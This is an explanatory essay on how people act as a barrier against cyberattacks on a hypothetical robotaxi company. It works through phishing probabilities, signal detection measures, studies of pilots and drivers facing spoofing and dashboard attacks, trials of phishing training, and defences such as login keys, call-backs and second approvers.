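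Verizon examined offers from criminal brokers who sell access to organisations they have already broken into. Access through an ordinary account typically cost around $700, and through an administrator's account around $1,300. These prices suggest that some attackers can skip the difficult first step cheaply. They don't show whether the broker deceived an employee or attacked a server, and a buyer may not care.

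Few of the cases involve anything like a robotaxi. Verizon calls its information on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, "sparse". About 8% of ENISA's incidents affected transport, but that figure covers the whole sector. The 62% covers only breaches, in which an intruder obtains data. If an intruder stopped 100 of Larkline's cars without obtaining any data, the attack would be an incident but not a breach, so the 62% would not include it. Verizon's category for people as targets also excludes AI chatbots, so a web agent that acted on a fraudulent pop-up would presumably fall into another category.

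### Two hundred employees as a gate and as an alarm

An attacker who can approach many people needs only one of them to make a mistake. Suppose Larkline has 200 employees, and each independently has a 2% chance of falling for a deceptive message:

chance that at least one falls for it = 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The 2% is realistic for a simple test. Many companies test their staff with imitation phishing messages. Verizon reports a median click rate of 1.4% for email, which would still give a 94% chance of at least one click among 200 people. The median was about 2% for calls and text messages, though that figure comes from only 35 campaigns. These are chances of a first mistake, which does not always lead to a break-in.

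Training alone can't make this group a reliable gate. If it halved the individual rate to 1%, the chance of at least one victim would still be 87%. To cut that chance to 10%, Larkline would need an individual rate of about 0.05%, or one mistake in 1,900 messages. It could get almost the same result by letting only five people give the dangerous command. Even if each of them still made mistakes 2% of the time, the chance of at least one victim would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

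The same arithmetic favours the defender when one good response is enough. If each of 200 employees independently has a 10% chance of reporting the message, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion. So although at least one of them will almost certainly fall for the message, at least one will almost certainly report it.

A report helps only if it arrives in time and someone acts on it. Suppose staff read the message at random times over an eight-hour day, and each either falls for it (2%), reports it (10%) or ignores it (88%). The table shows the chance that Larkline removes the message from every inbox before anyone falls for it.

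| Time from the first report to removal | Chance that nobody falls for it |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 2 hours | 31% |
| Larkline never removes it | 2% |

Even an instant response fails about one time in six, because the first person to react is sometimes a victim. A slow response wastes most of the benefit. For example, the malicious versions of axios stayed available for more than two hours after users posted warnings.

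An attacker can also reduce the chance of being reported by approaching fewer people. A message to five employees has about a 10% chance of deceiving at least one of them and a 59% chance of going unreported. The caller who asks Larkline's help desk for a new password speaks to one person, so 199 alert colleagues can help only if that person consults one of them.

These calculations assume that employees are equally and independently likely to make a mistake, and neither assumption is quite true. According to Verizon, companies that monitor data leaks find that a small group of employees commits many of the policy violations. Falling for a deception may follow a similar pattern. If ten of Larkline's employees each fell for 40% of messages and the rest never did, the average would still be 2%, but the chance of at least one victim would rise slightly, to 99.4%. The problem would be easier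 to remedy, though, because Larkline could start by limiting what those ten accounts can do.

People's chances of being deceived are not independent when everyone receives the same message. If one message in five is convincing enough to deceive 10% of its readers and the others deceive nobody, the average is again 2%, but the chance that a given message deceives anyone falls from 98% to 20%. A message that succeeds deceives about 20 people.

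Reports depend on each other too. A message that fools many people probably also arouses less suspicion, so Larkline may be least likely to get a report when it needs one most. People may also assume that someone else has already reported the problem. Booth and colleagues suspected something similar of the students who let a robot into their dormitory. Even under much worse assumptions, at least one of 200 people is still very likely to report the message, but "one in a billion" holds only for the idealised model.

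### When the design asks too much

In 1999, shortly before Mitnick's testimony, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse of University College London published *Users Are Not the Enemy*. They collected 139 questionnaires about passwords and interviewed 30 people at two companies. Staff had to remember many passwords and change them regularly, so they wrote them down or chose similar ones. Security departments told them little about the threats, which left them to guess what needed protection. Personal passwords also got in the way of people who shared their work. Adams and Sasse concluded that staff broke the rules largely because the rules were incompatible with their jobs, not because they didn't care about security.

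Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich developed the argument in *Transforming the ‘Weakest Link’* (2001). They wanted designers to consider users' abilities, tasks and work environment as well as the technology.

*Out to Explore the Cybersecurity Planet* gives further examples. People who must change a password regularly often make a small, predictable change to the old one, and attackers adjust their guesses to match. A common program for connecting to a remote computer displays a long code on first use and asks whether to continue. Most people answer "yes" without checking the code because doing so is tedious. The paper suggests taking such choices away from users. For example, American guidelines from 2017 accept a secret of only six digits if a computer picks it at random and limits the number of failed guesses. Users then don't have to invent a strong password, and an attacker limited to ten guesses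 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.

Recent attacks put staff in a similar position. In one common method that Verizon describes, attackers flood an employee's inbox with junk mail, then pose as the help desk in a workplace chat and offer to fix the problem. The employee gives them access to the computer through a tool the company has approved. Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape* likewise reports that ENISA saw attackers rely more on trusted communication platforms. Telling staff to be suspicious of strangers helps little when a stranger's messages appear in the same window as their colleagues' messages. A company can instead block outsiders from starting such chats, which default settings often allow.

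Adams and Sasse's evidence consists mainly of what people said about passwords, and it does not measure how many break-ins a better design would have prevented. Better passwords would not have stopped the axios maintainer from installing a fake update. Design also cannot remove every choice, because making choices is the job of some workers, such as Larkline's remote assistants and help desk staff.

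Defenders of the weakest-link claim can also reply, correctly, that blame is irrelevant. An attacker can use a password from an overworked employee just as well as one from a careless employee, and an attack tree does not record who was at fault. Adams and Sasse would hardly have disagreed, since they observed that hackers paid more attention to the human link than security designers did.

But the cause of a failure matters when Larkline decides what to change. Training or stricter rules might help if staff fail because they are careless, but if they fail because nobody could reliably recognise an engineer from a voice on the phone, Larkline has to change how it resets passwords. Its new logins made the help desk seven times as costly to deceive with the same people working there, so their apparent weakness had come mostly from the procedure.

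### The version of the claim that survives

Deceiving a person is probably the cheapest attack when one employee's ordinary permissions can affect many machines and a plausible request is enough to make that employee use them. Larkline's help desk met both conditions before the new logins. Open-source maintainers often meet them too, because one person's login is enough to publish code that thousands of companies install. This version of the claim rests on cases and reasoning about costs, since no breach statistic measures what an attack costs the attacker.

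People are not always the weakest link. For someone who wants to stop one car, using a traffic cone is easier than deceiving anyone, and in Verizon's latest data, more breaches began with a software flaw than with phishing and pretexting combined. Calling people the weakest link is also a poor argument for removing them from a system, because the staff who might let an attacker in are often the first to notice one. Larkline would learn more by listing its dangerous commands and asking, for each, how many people can issue it alone and how quickly a colleague would notice a mistake.

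## Measuring how well people stop an attack

Suppose an attacker has shifted the reported position of one of Larkline's cars, so the map shows it two streets from its real position. The car reaches a blocked road and sends a remote assistant a request for a way round. The assistant's screen shows both the map and a camera picture, which do not match. To stop the attack, the assistant has to notice the mismatch, work out what it means and respond correctly in time.

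Barrier effectiveness is the probability that a barrier stops an attack that reaches it. For a human barrier, it is the product of three probabilities:

barrier effectiveness = P(notice) × P(correct diagnosis, given notice) × P(correct action in time, given diagnosis)

If Larkline's assistants notice 80% of such attacks, correctly diagnose 60% of those they notice, and act correctly and in time in 90% of the cases they diagnose, they stop about 43% of attacks (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9). More than half of the attacks succeed, even though the assistants do fairly well at each step. Measuring the steps separately also shows where an improvement would help most. A better stop button that raised correct and timely action to 100% would increase the share of attacks stopped only to 48%, while raising correct diagnosis from 60% to 80% would increase it to about 58%.

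Larkline would need about 95 staged attacks to estimate an effectiveness of 43% to within ten percentage points. Estimates for the later steps would rest on fewer cases, because assistants would notice about 76 of the 95 attacks and correctly diagnose only about 46.

The formula leaves out attacks that people stop without recognizing them as attacks. An assistant who thinks the car's receiver is broken may also tell the car to pull over. If this happens in half of the cases that assistants notice but misdiagnose, it adds 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, which brings the total to 0.59. The formula therefore gives a minimum whenever the same response works for a fault and for an attack. A wrong diagnosis can still cause trouble later, because Larkline's mechanics would replace a working receiver and the attacker could try again the next day.

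### Misses, false alarms and sensitivity

An assistant can also stop a car that nobody has attacked. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people and machines tell a signal from noise, sorts judgements into four kinds:

| | Assistant reports an attack | Assistant reports no attack |
|---|---|---|
| There is an attack | Hit | Miss |
| There is no attack | False alarm | Correct rejection |

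The hit rate is the share of attacks that the assistant reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of attack-free cases that the assistant reports as attacks. Both are necessary because an assistant who reports an attack every time has a perfect hit rate but is useless. Overall accuracy is no better than the hit rate alone, because if one check in 100 involves an attack, an assistant who always answers "no attack" is right 99% of the time.

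The theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well someone can tell attacks from ordinary cases, called sensitivity or d′, and a measure of how reluctant that person is to report an attack, called the criterion or c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 85% into about 1.04 and 15% into about −1.04. An assistant with 85% hits and 15% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 2.07 and a c of zero. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero.

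A colleague with 67% hits and 5% false alarms has almost the same d′, but a c of 0.6. This person sees the difference almost equally well but waits for stronger evidence. Telling the colleague to be more suspicious would produce more hits but also more false alarms. A sharper camera picture could improve both rates.

### Checking a drone's position by eye

Researchers at Duke University measured how well people can detect when a drone's GPS position is false. Their testbed feeds false GPS coordinates to a simulated drone while its camera keeps showing the ground at its true position. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues report the results for 36 participants, who each supervised several drones in one mission with a low workload and one with a high workload. From time to time, the system prompted participants to check a drone's position by switching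 on its camera and comparing the view with the map. They then reported whether the position on the map was correct.

The participants made 641 attempts and mainly compared three kinds of feature:

| Feature compared | Share of attempts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

The overall error rate was about 17%. Participants made the fewest errors when they compared roads, but this does not prove that roads are the best feature to use. Participants chose what to compare, and they may have chosen roads mostly where the roads were distinctive. The difference of five percentage points between roads and terrain could also be due to chance.

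Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, studied how participants checked for hacking. They used a hidden Markov model, which explains a series of visible actions as steps between hidden states. They found two dominant strategies, with no significant difference in how often they led to a correct answer, and concluded that it is feasible for people and automation to detect such attacks together.

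Participants correctly identified 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false warnings, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.1. This is respectable for people with no formal training in the task. Increasing the number of drones from three to six had no significant effect on detection, but average damage from flying into hazard areas more than tripled. A test that counted only correct detections would not have shown this increase in damage.

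The experiment provides little evidence about P(notice), because the system signaled when participants should look. Its error rates mainly measure diagnosis. Larkline's assistant was asked about a blocked road, not about the car's position, and so might never compare the map with the picture.

### Deciding when to ask the operator

If people check well when asked, the system needs a rule for when to ask. Requests take up the operator's time, but the longer the system waits between them, the further an attacker can lead the drone off course. Elfar and colleagues modeled this problem as a game in which the drone and its operator play against the attacker.

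The game takes place on a map divided into squares. On each turn the drone heads for one of the eight neighbouring squares, and the attacker can divert it by one compass direction, so a drone heading north may instead fly north-west or north-east. The model rules out larger deviations because the drone's other defences could detect them.

The drone has no access to its true position, so its plan must not depend on what the attacker has done. In an ordinary game of this type, however, both players can see every move. Elfar and colleagues solved this by changing the order of play, in what they call a delayed-action game. The model stores several drone moves in a row and applies the attacker's responses, one by one, only when the operator is about to make a check. The drone ends up in the same place as if the two sides had taken turns, but its plan cannot use the attacker's moves. If the check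 succeeds, the drone corrects its estimated position and a new round begins. If it fails, the drone keeps its old estimate and can request another check.

The chance of a successful check depends on the two places the operator has to compare. An operator can tell a motorway junction on the map from open water on the camera more easily than they can distinguish two grids of similar streets. To estimate this chance, the researchers asked people to rate the similarity of 100 pairs of places on a five-point scale. They then trained a model to predict the ratings from the roads, terrain and landmarks in each pair. The estimates are based on these similarity ratings rather than directly on the 641 attempts, and an operator in the middle of a mission might do worse than estimated.

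Software then searched for the route and check time that guaranteed the highest chance of success whatever the attacker did. On a ten-by-ten grid, this guaranteed chance fell as the drone waited longer before the check. Checking after six moves was a good compromise because it was about as reliable as checking after seven or eight and required a smaller detour.

The method limits the operator's workload by capping the number of checks in a mission. In the example, the drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target against the worst possible attack. With four checks, it might still get through, especially against a less skilful attacker.

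These results depend on generous assumptions. The attacker could not act during the first stretch of the flight, and the model left out the operator's skill, current workload and any effect of repeating the task. Building the model for eight moves took an hour and a half on a desktop computer, and the time grows steeply with each further move. The researchers also tested the routes with people, but only showed them pictures. One group found places on the safer route harder to confuse with the target. Another group showed no clear difference, and its members said they had too little time to look at all the pictures.

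For Larkline, the cap matters more than the exact route. If each of its 600 cars requested a position check every ten minutes, each of the fourteen assistants would receive about 257 requests an hour, or one every 14 seconds. The company would have to reserve the checks for cars whose sensors disagree, and do them at places that look different from anywhere else in the city.

### Why most alarms would be false

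Even good checks produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. The base rate is how often attacks occur among all the cases a person or detector must judge. Suppose 1% of Larkline's position checks involve an attack, and assistants miss 15% of attacks and raise a false alarm in 15% of the other cases. Of 10,000 checks:

| | Number of checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 85 |
| No attack | 9,900 | 1,485 |
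| **Total** | **10,000** | **1,570** |

Only 85 of the 1,570 alarms, or about 5%, are correct. The share is this low because harmless cases outnumber attacks 99 to 1, not because the assistants have become worse at the task.

A second opinion makes alarms more reliable. If another assistant independently checks every case, both will raise an alarm in about 72 of the attacks and 223 of the other cases, so a double alarm is right about 24% of the time. But if Larkline acts only on double alarms, it misses 28% of attacks instead of 15%. Two assistants who look at the same foggy picture may also make the same mistake, and then the second alarm adds little evidence. Comparing the car's lidar readings with its street map would probably be a more independent check.

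An alarm that is right 5% of the time can still be worth acting on. If pulling a car over costs Larkline 1 unit and an undetected attack costs 100, responding to all 1,570 alarms costs 1,570 units and saves 8,500 on the 85 real attacks. If an undetected attack costs only 10 units, the saving falls to 850, and Larkline would do better to wait for more evidence.

The base rate also affects how to interpret an experiment's results. In the Duke missions, eight of the 15 warnings each participant received were real. At the participants' hit and false-alarm rates, a verdict of "attack" would be right about 85% of the time. If only one warning in 100 were real, the same rates would make that verdict right about 5% of the time.

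### People miss more attacks when attacks are rare

That calculation assumes that people's skill stays the same as attacks become rarer, which is probably too optimistic. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants a simulated office job that involved 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. At 1%, each attack was significantly more likely to succeed. As attacks became rarer, accuracy declined logarithmically, falling by about the same amount each time their share of the emails halved.

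A participant in the 1% condition would have seen only about three attacks, so one mistake changes that person's hit rate by about a third. The result depends on averaging over many people and is therefore a poor basis for predicting how one employee will perform.

As automatic filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain, an effect Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox". The filters can still be worth having. Suppose Larkline receives 1,000 malicious messages a year and its staff miss 20% of them, so 200 succeed. A filter that blocks 95% leaves 50. If the staff then miss 40% because attacks are rarer, 20 succeed. That is twice the 10 expected at the old miss rate, but a tenth of the 200 that succeeded before the filter.

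An attacker could also exploit the effect by sending few attacks and waiting. The experiment used email, and the effect could be larger or smaller for someone who compares camera pictures with a map. But serious attacks on a robotaxi service are likely to be much rarer than one case in 100, so a test in which half the cases are attacks will probably overstate how well the staff detect them.

### Student pilots and a faulty test

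Aircraft cockpits are a good place to study people who are not expecting an attack, because pilots already train for instrument failures. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) put 30 student pilots through three simulated flights in a small Cessna. In one, false distances and headings pointed towards the wrong airport. In another, a false heading pointed towards the wrong one of two parallel runways, in weather too poor for pilots to check by looking outside. In the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

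The pilots took 46.7 seconds to respond on average. A Larkline car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 650 metres in that time. The average was 52.3 seconds for the seven beginners, 46.9 for the 14 intermediate pilots and 42.0 for the nine most advanced.

All 30 pilots appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. A questionnaire beforehand had asked them how well they understood the risks of GPS, which might have made them more suspicious than usual. More experienced pilots were more likely to radio for help when they were unsure. Calling for help is a sensible response to a fault or an attack, but the three-step formula doesn't count it as a success.

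Durieux and colleagues report that experience had a significant effect on response time, but their test does not support this. They used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. For the effect to be significant, the result, called F, has to exceed a critical value that depends on the number of groups and people. That value is usually 3.35 for three groups with 30 people in total, but the paper gives 7.71, which would fit two groups of three numbers each.

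The test seems to have mistakenly compared the groups' labels with their response times in seconds. Comparing the level numbers 1, 2 and 3 with the three unrounded average times gives exactly the reported F of 221.90. This comparison would have given a "significant" result even if all three groups had been equally fast.

The averages may still reflect a real difference, and a separate test linked experience to how well the pilots coped. But the paper does not report how much individual times varied, so readers cannot tell whether the ten-second gap between beginners and advanced pilots is large.

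The simulator also had limits that could bias the results in either direction. It could not falsify the moving map, so a pilot who looked there could see the true position. But it also lacked alarms and air traffic controllers, who might have noticed an aircraft leaving its route.

### When a warning helps and when it misleads

Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, tested whether a warning would help. They recruited 22 pilots with 140 to 23,000 hours of flight experience and told them the study was about cockpit design. The pilots had to turn left at a set distance before a radio beacon. In the attack, the needle that points to the beacon swung round too early, as though the aircraft had already passed over it, so a pilot who relied on the needle would turn too soon.

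Each pilot flew once with a warning and once without. An air traffic controller said the aircraft might be under a cyber-attack, and then refused further radio contact. For half of the pilots the warning was true. The table shows how many turned at the right place, after the researchers had excluded one pilot:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| No attack | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

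The true warning seems to have helped three pilots and the false one seems to have misled three, so the warnings made no difference to the total number of errors. The groups were too small to establish either effect with confidence. Gontar and colleagues found that pilots under attack made significantly more errors overall, but their test treats two flights by the same pilot as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the additional errors, because the pilots in the attack group had on average six times as many flight hours as the others.

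If the figures in the table were exact, the value of such a warning would depend heavily on how often warnings were true. A true warning would prevent 30 errors per 100 flights, and a false one would cause 27. If only 5% of warnings were true, 1,000 warnings would prevent about 15 errors and cause about 259. A more specific warning might do much better. The study's warning was deliberately vague, and pilots said afterwards that they wanted to know which systems were affected.

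False warnings also add to pilots' workload. Pilots rated it 24 out of 100 in an ordinary flight and 37 after a false warning. An attack raised it to 42 with a warning and 49 without one. Under attack, pilots also spent less time looking at the basic flying instruments, so an attack on navigation could make an unrelated mistake more likely.

### Safe landings and successful attacks

Airline pilots did better, at least at avoiding a crash. *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) tested 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 against three attacks in a simulator, and all of them handled every flight safely. This is encouraging, but with only 30 pilots, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

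One attack moved the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, about two kilometres too far along. No alarm sounded, and the descent looked normal at first. Twenty-six of the 30 pilots abandoned their first approach, on average at 930 feet and little more than a minute before touchdown. The other four saw the runway well enough to correct their course and land.

Whether the pilots stopped this attack depends on the attacker's goal. They prevented a crash every time, but only four of the 30 prevented flight delays and wasted fuel. A figure for barrier effectiveness therefore needs to specify the attacker's goal, as does a claim about the weakest link.

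The pilots could respond safely with or without an exact diagnosis. Eight worked out that only the glideslope was wrong and kept using the part of the landing system that gives sideways guidance. Eleven could not identify the problem precisely and switched to a different method of approach.

In the other two attacks, false alarms led some pilots to switch off systems that protected them. In one, false radar echoes triggered a warning that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. Twenty pilots climbed away the first time, as their training requires, and 12 eventually switched the system off. In the other, signals from nonexistent aircraft triggered repeated collision warnings, each with an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots followed an average of four or five instructions before turning the system down, and 11 of the 30 eventually switched it off. They had correctly judged the alarms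 to be false, but the system could no longer warn them of a real aircraft on a collision course.

Smith and colleagues had told the pilots that the study concerned cyber-attacks, though not which ones or when. Gontar's pilots were not told this. That difference, the airline pilots' training and the different attacks could each explain some of the difference in results. The A320 pilots also flew without the usual second crew member, who might have spotted the false glideslope earlier or might have had to be convinced that it was false.

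### Drivers in hacked vehicles

Drivers have less training for faults than pilots do and much less time to respond. *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025) tested 50 drivers on a real road in a medium-sized truck. During the drive, an attack disabled the speedometer and engine gauge, lit every warning light, including a red "Stop" light, and set off constant beeping. The attack lasted 60 seconds or until the driver stopped.

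Some drivers knew nothing beforehand. Others had heard that an attack was possible, and a third group had also received basic instructions for responding to one. The table shows how many stopped:

| Information before the drive | Ordinary drivers who stopped | Professional drivers who stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 11 | 5 of 6 |
| A warning | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| A warning and instructions | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 |

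The uninformed drivers almost certainly noticed the lights and the beeping, so P(notice) must have been close to 1. Ten of the 11 ordinary drivers carried on anyway. They had trouble knowing what the signals meant or what to do about them, so a louder alarm would probably not have helped.

Drivers took an average of 30.3 seconds to react without information, 16.1 seconds with a warning, and 7.5 seconds with a warning and instructions. The journal version of the study, *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, reports the same averages. Lanigan measured the time until the driver fully released the accelerator, and recorded 60 seconds for drivers who never did. The 30.3-second average would therefore have been higher if the attack had lasted longer and some drivers had still not reacted. Stopping is also only a rough measure of success. It was a reasonable choice on this road,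 but stopping a truck in a tunnel or a fast lane may be what the attacker wants.

Drivers in simulators have also mistaken attacks for faults. Colorado State University's *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?* describes an experiment by Aliebrahimi in which some participants thought the attack was a problem with the car. In *A Simulator Study on Drivers’ Response and Perception Towards Vehicle Cyberattacks*, ten drivers responded differently to each type of attack, so a result for a disabled dashboard may not apply to a false navigation message.

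The experiment closest to a robotaxi ride is Ban and Jeon's *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*. They put 45 people in a simulated car that drove itself at 55 mph. One group had nothing else to do, another typed on a laptop, and a third typed while playing a spoken word game. After nearly two minutes, a message about an attack appeared on the car's screen with a beep.

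The researchers tested how well participants understood what was happening on the road, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those with no other task scored 84, and the two groups that typed scored about 30. The groups differed much less in how quickly they pressed a pedal, taking 3.8 seconds without another task and about 4.6 seconds with one. The beep brought nearly everyone's attention back to the screen, whether or not they knew what was on the road. Because a pedal press counted as the response to every message, from a wrong name on the display to a changed destination, participants could respond quickly without understanding what was happening.

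## Making people a better barrier

Brief instructions got every driver in Lanigan's experiment to stop the truck, but the drivers used them on the same trip, against an attack that lit up the whole dashboard. An employee at Larkline might have to recognise a deceptive message months after a course, while busy with other work. Larkline can train its staff to recognise these messages better and arrange their work so that less depends on whether they do.

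### How much phishing training helps

In embedded training, employees who click on the link in an imitation phishing email see a page of advice. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider, in eight monthly rounds during 2023, with emails drawn from a set of ten. They randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of advice after a click, and the fifth, the control group, saw only an error message.

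The trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. Training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5% after the researchers adjusted for differences between the emails and other factors. The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Training made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation message. If training cut each Larkline employee's risk from 2% to 1.8%, the chance that at least one of 200 would fall for a message would drop only from 98% to 97%.

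Most people barely looked at the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who received one without finishing it, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues point out that finishing a plain page of advice brought no such benefit, which is evidence against this explanation. But an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish, so those who finish one may still be a more careful group. Compulsory annual courses did no better, since staff who had just taken one clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

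An earlier trial suggests that training can even backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes how a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the participants saw a voluntary training page if they fell for an email, and this half clicked more. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. False confidence may therefore explain the result, but only 151 people completed the questionnaire.

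Two other studies had better results. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) tested 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland with three emails over six weeks. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies for a year. Anyone who fell for an email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The table also includes a second test from the 15-month trial, in which two thirds of the participants saw a warning above each imitation email.

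| Study and measure | Result without the measure | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues: training after a click | About 14% clicked | About 12% clicked |
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months: voluntary training page | 5.2% of emails clicked | 6.1% of emails clicked |
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months: warning above the email | 10.1% of emails clicked | 3.6% with a short warning, 3.3% with a detailed one |
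| Lain and colleagues, six weeks: training page | 7.9% of those who failed one test failed all three | 0.7% failed all three |
| Tóth and colleagues: compulsory course | 8.5% failed in the first month | 4.2% failed in the last quarter |

The six-week result rests on very few people. Ten employees in the control group failed all three tests, compared with one in the trained group, and similar shares of both groups failed exactly two. Another group received no advice, only an email saying that a second failure would mean compulsory training, and 1.5% of those who had failed once went on to fail all three. The benefit therefore seems to come from the reminder rather than the lesson. Reminders wear off, which may be why a training page helped over six weeks but not over 15 months. Neither compulsory training for the most susceptible staff nor a box of chocolates for reporting an email brought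 a significant improvement.

The fall that Tóth and colleagues report is harder to interpret because they had no untrained group. The emails changed from month to month, and failure rates for individual templates ranged from 0% to 36%, so easier emails could have produced much of the improvement. Tóth and colleagues also note that about 70% of those who failed once did not fail again, but this could occur without training, since someone with a constant 5% chance of failing each test would pass the next five about 77% of the time.

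*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined why some people keep clicking, using records of 17 campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. Much of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. The click and the training page that followed it added between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points to the chance of clicking again, depending on the statistical method. After pages that combined an emotional appeal with a request to report suspicious messages, the added risk was close to zero. This is promising, but the emails changed along with the pages and may explain the result. If susceptibility is mostly stable, Larkline would gain more by limiting what its most susceptible employees' accounts can do than by giving them more training.

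Warnings reduced clicks by about two thirds, more than any other measure in the table. However, the company put them only on the imitation emails, so a warning almost certainly meant that the email was a test. A real filter would also flag some legitimate emails, and staff might learn to ignore its warnings.

### Reporting as a separate skill

A low click rate does not show whether anyone at Larkline would report a suspicious email. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting. In the 15-month trial, the company gave staff a button for reporting emails, and participants reported 11,035 of the 117,864 imitation emails, or 9.4%. This is close to the 10% assumed earlier for Larkline's 200 employees.

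About 10% of these reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that a message to 100 employees would bring 8 to 25 reports, with a high probability of at least one in the first five minutes. If reports are independent, that probability is high with 25 reports (93%) but only 57% with eight.

Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months. On average, 68% of their reports were correct. An automatic filter handled most reports, leaving about 1.5 a day for a person to examine at a company where 21,000 people had the reporting button. In five months the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns. Employees who learned that a report had been correct later reported more, although the trial did not compare them with a fully random group.

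People who make a mistake can still help by reporting it. Among employees who got no training page, 6% of those who took the dangerous step, such as entering a password, reported the email immediately afterwards. Larkline might lose these reports if it punished people for clicking. Training pages may slightly encourage reporting. Hydari and colleagues found that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of reporting the next email by 0.8 percentage points, from an overall rate of 5.6%.

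### Login keys, call-backs and second approvers

Ho and colleagues suggest that technical measures may be a better investment than training. They recommend hardware login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. They did not test either, but it is easy to see why a login key works.

Suppose an attacker copies Larkline's login page perfectly, at an address that differs by one letter. An engineer who enters a password and a six-digit code from a phone gives both to the attacker, who can use them on the real site seconds later. With a login key, the engineer has no code to give away. When the engineer registers the key, it creates a secret tied to the real site's address. At each login, the site sends a random number, the browser passes the site's address to the key, and the key signs a reply with the secret for that address. On the false page, the browser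 passes the false address. The key has no secret for that address, so it cannot produce a reply the real site would accept.

The login fails even if the engineer is fooled, so the barrier formula no longer depends on whether anyone notices the attack. A password manager also compares addresses, but the engineer can bypass it by copying the password into the fake site by hand.

Attackers can respond by avoiding the login. Malware like that on the axios maintainer's computer could let them use a session that the engineer has already opened. They can also try to recover the account by calling the help desk and pretending to be an engineer who has lost the key. A person must then decide again whether to trust them, which is why Larkline makes staff collect replacement keys in person. It could also stop a new key from commanding cars for the first day. A backup login by text message would undo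 much of this protection, because an attacker could choose the backup.

A call-back protects the help desk from callers who impersonate an engineer. The employee hangs up and dials the engineer's number from the staff directory, and must never use a number the caller supplies. An attacker can fake the incoming number and clone the engineer's voice, but the new call goes to the real engineer's phone. Attackers may respond by having the engineer's number moved to their own SIM card, or by having the directory entry changed a few days before they call. Larkline could refuse to call numbers that changed recently. It also needs a rule for when nobody answers, such as calling the engineer's manager, because the help desk will feel pressure to trust the caller during an outage.

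If an order needs a second approver, an attacker has to deceive two people. If each wrongly approves 20% of fraudulent orders and they judge independently, 4% get through. But if the second person approves 80% of the fraudulent orders that a trusted colleague has approved, 16% get through. An attacker can exploit this trust by getting the first person to vouch for the order. The second approver should therefore see the order itself, including how many cars it affects and where, instead of a colleague's summary.

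A second approval also takes time, which could be dangerous if a car is heading for a flooded road. Larkline's limit on stop orders allows for this, because only orders for more than ten cars need a colleague's approval.

### When the whole fleet asks at once

Unlike a login key, which works equally well however many people log in, a remote assistant can answer only one question at a time. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 showed why this limit matters.

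Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced confirmation checks at dark traffic lights as a precaution early in its deployment. The checks had worked during smaller power cuts, but during the San Francisco outage the requests formed a backlog. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars froze in the middle of rides. Requesting human confirmation is a sensible precaution for one uncertain car, but it works only if most other cars are not doing the same at that moment, and a power cut gives them all the same reason to do it.

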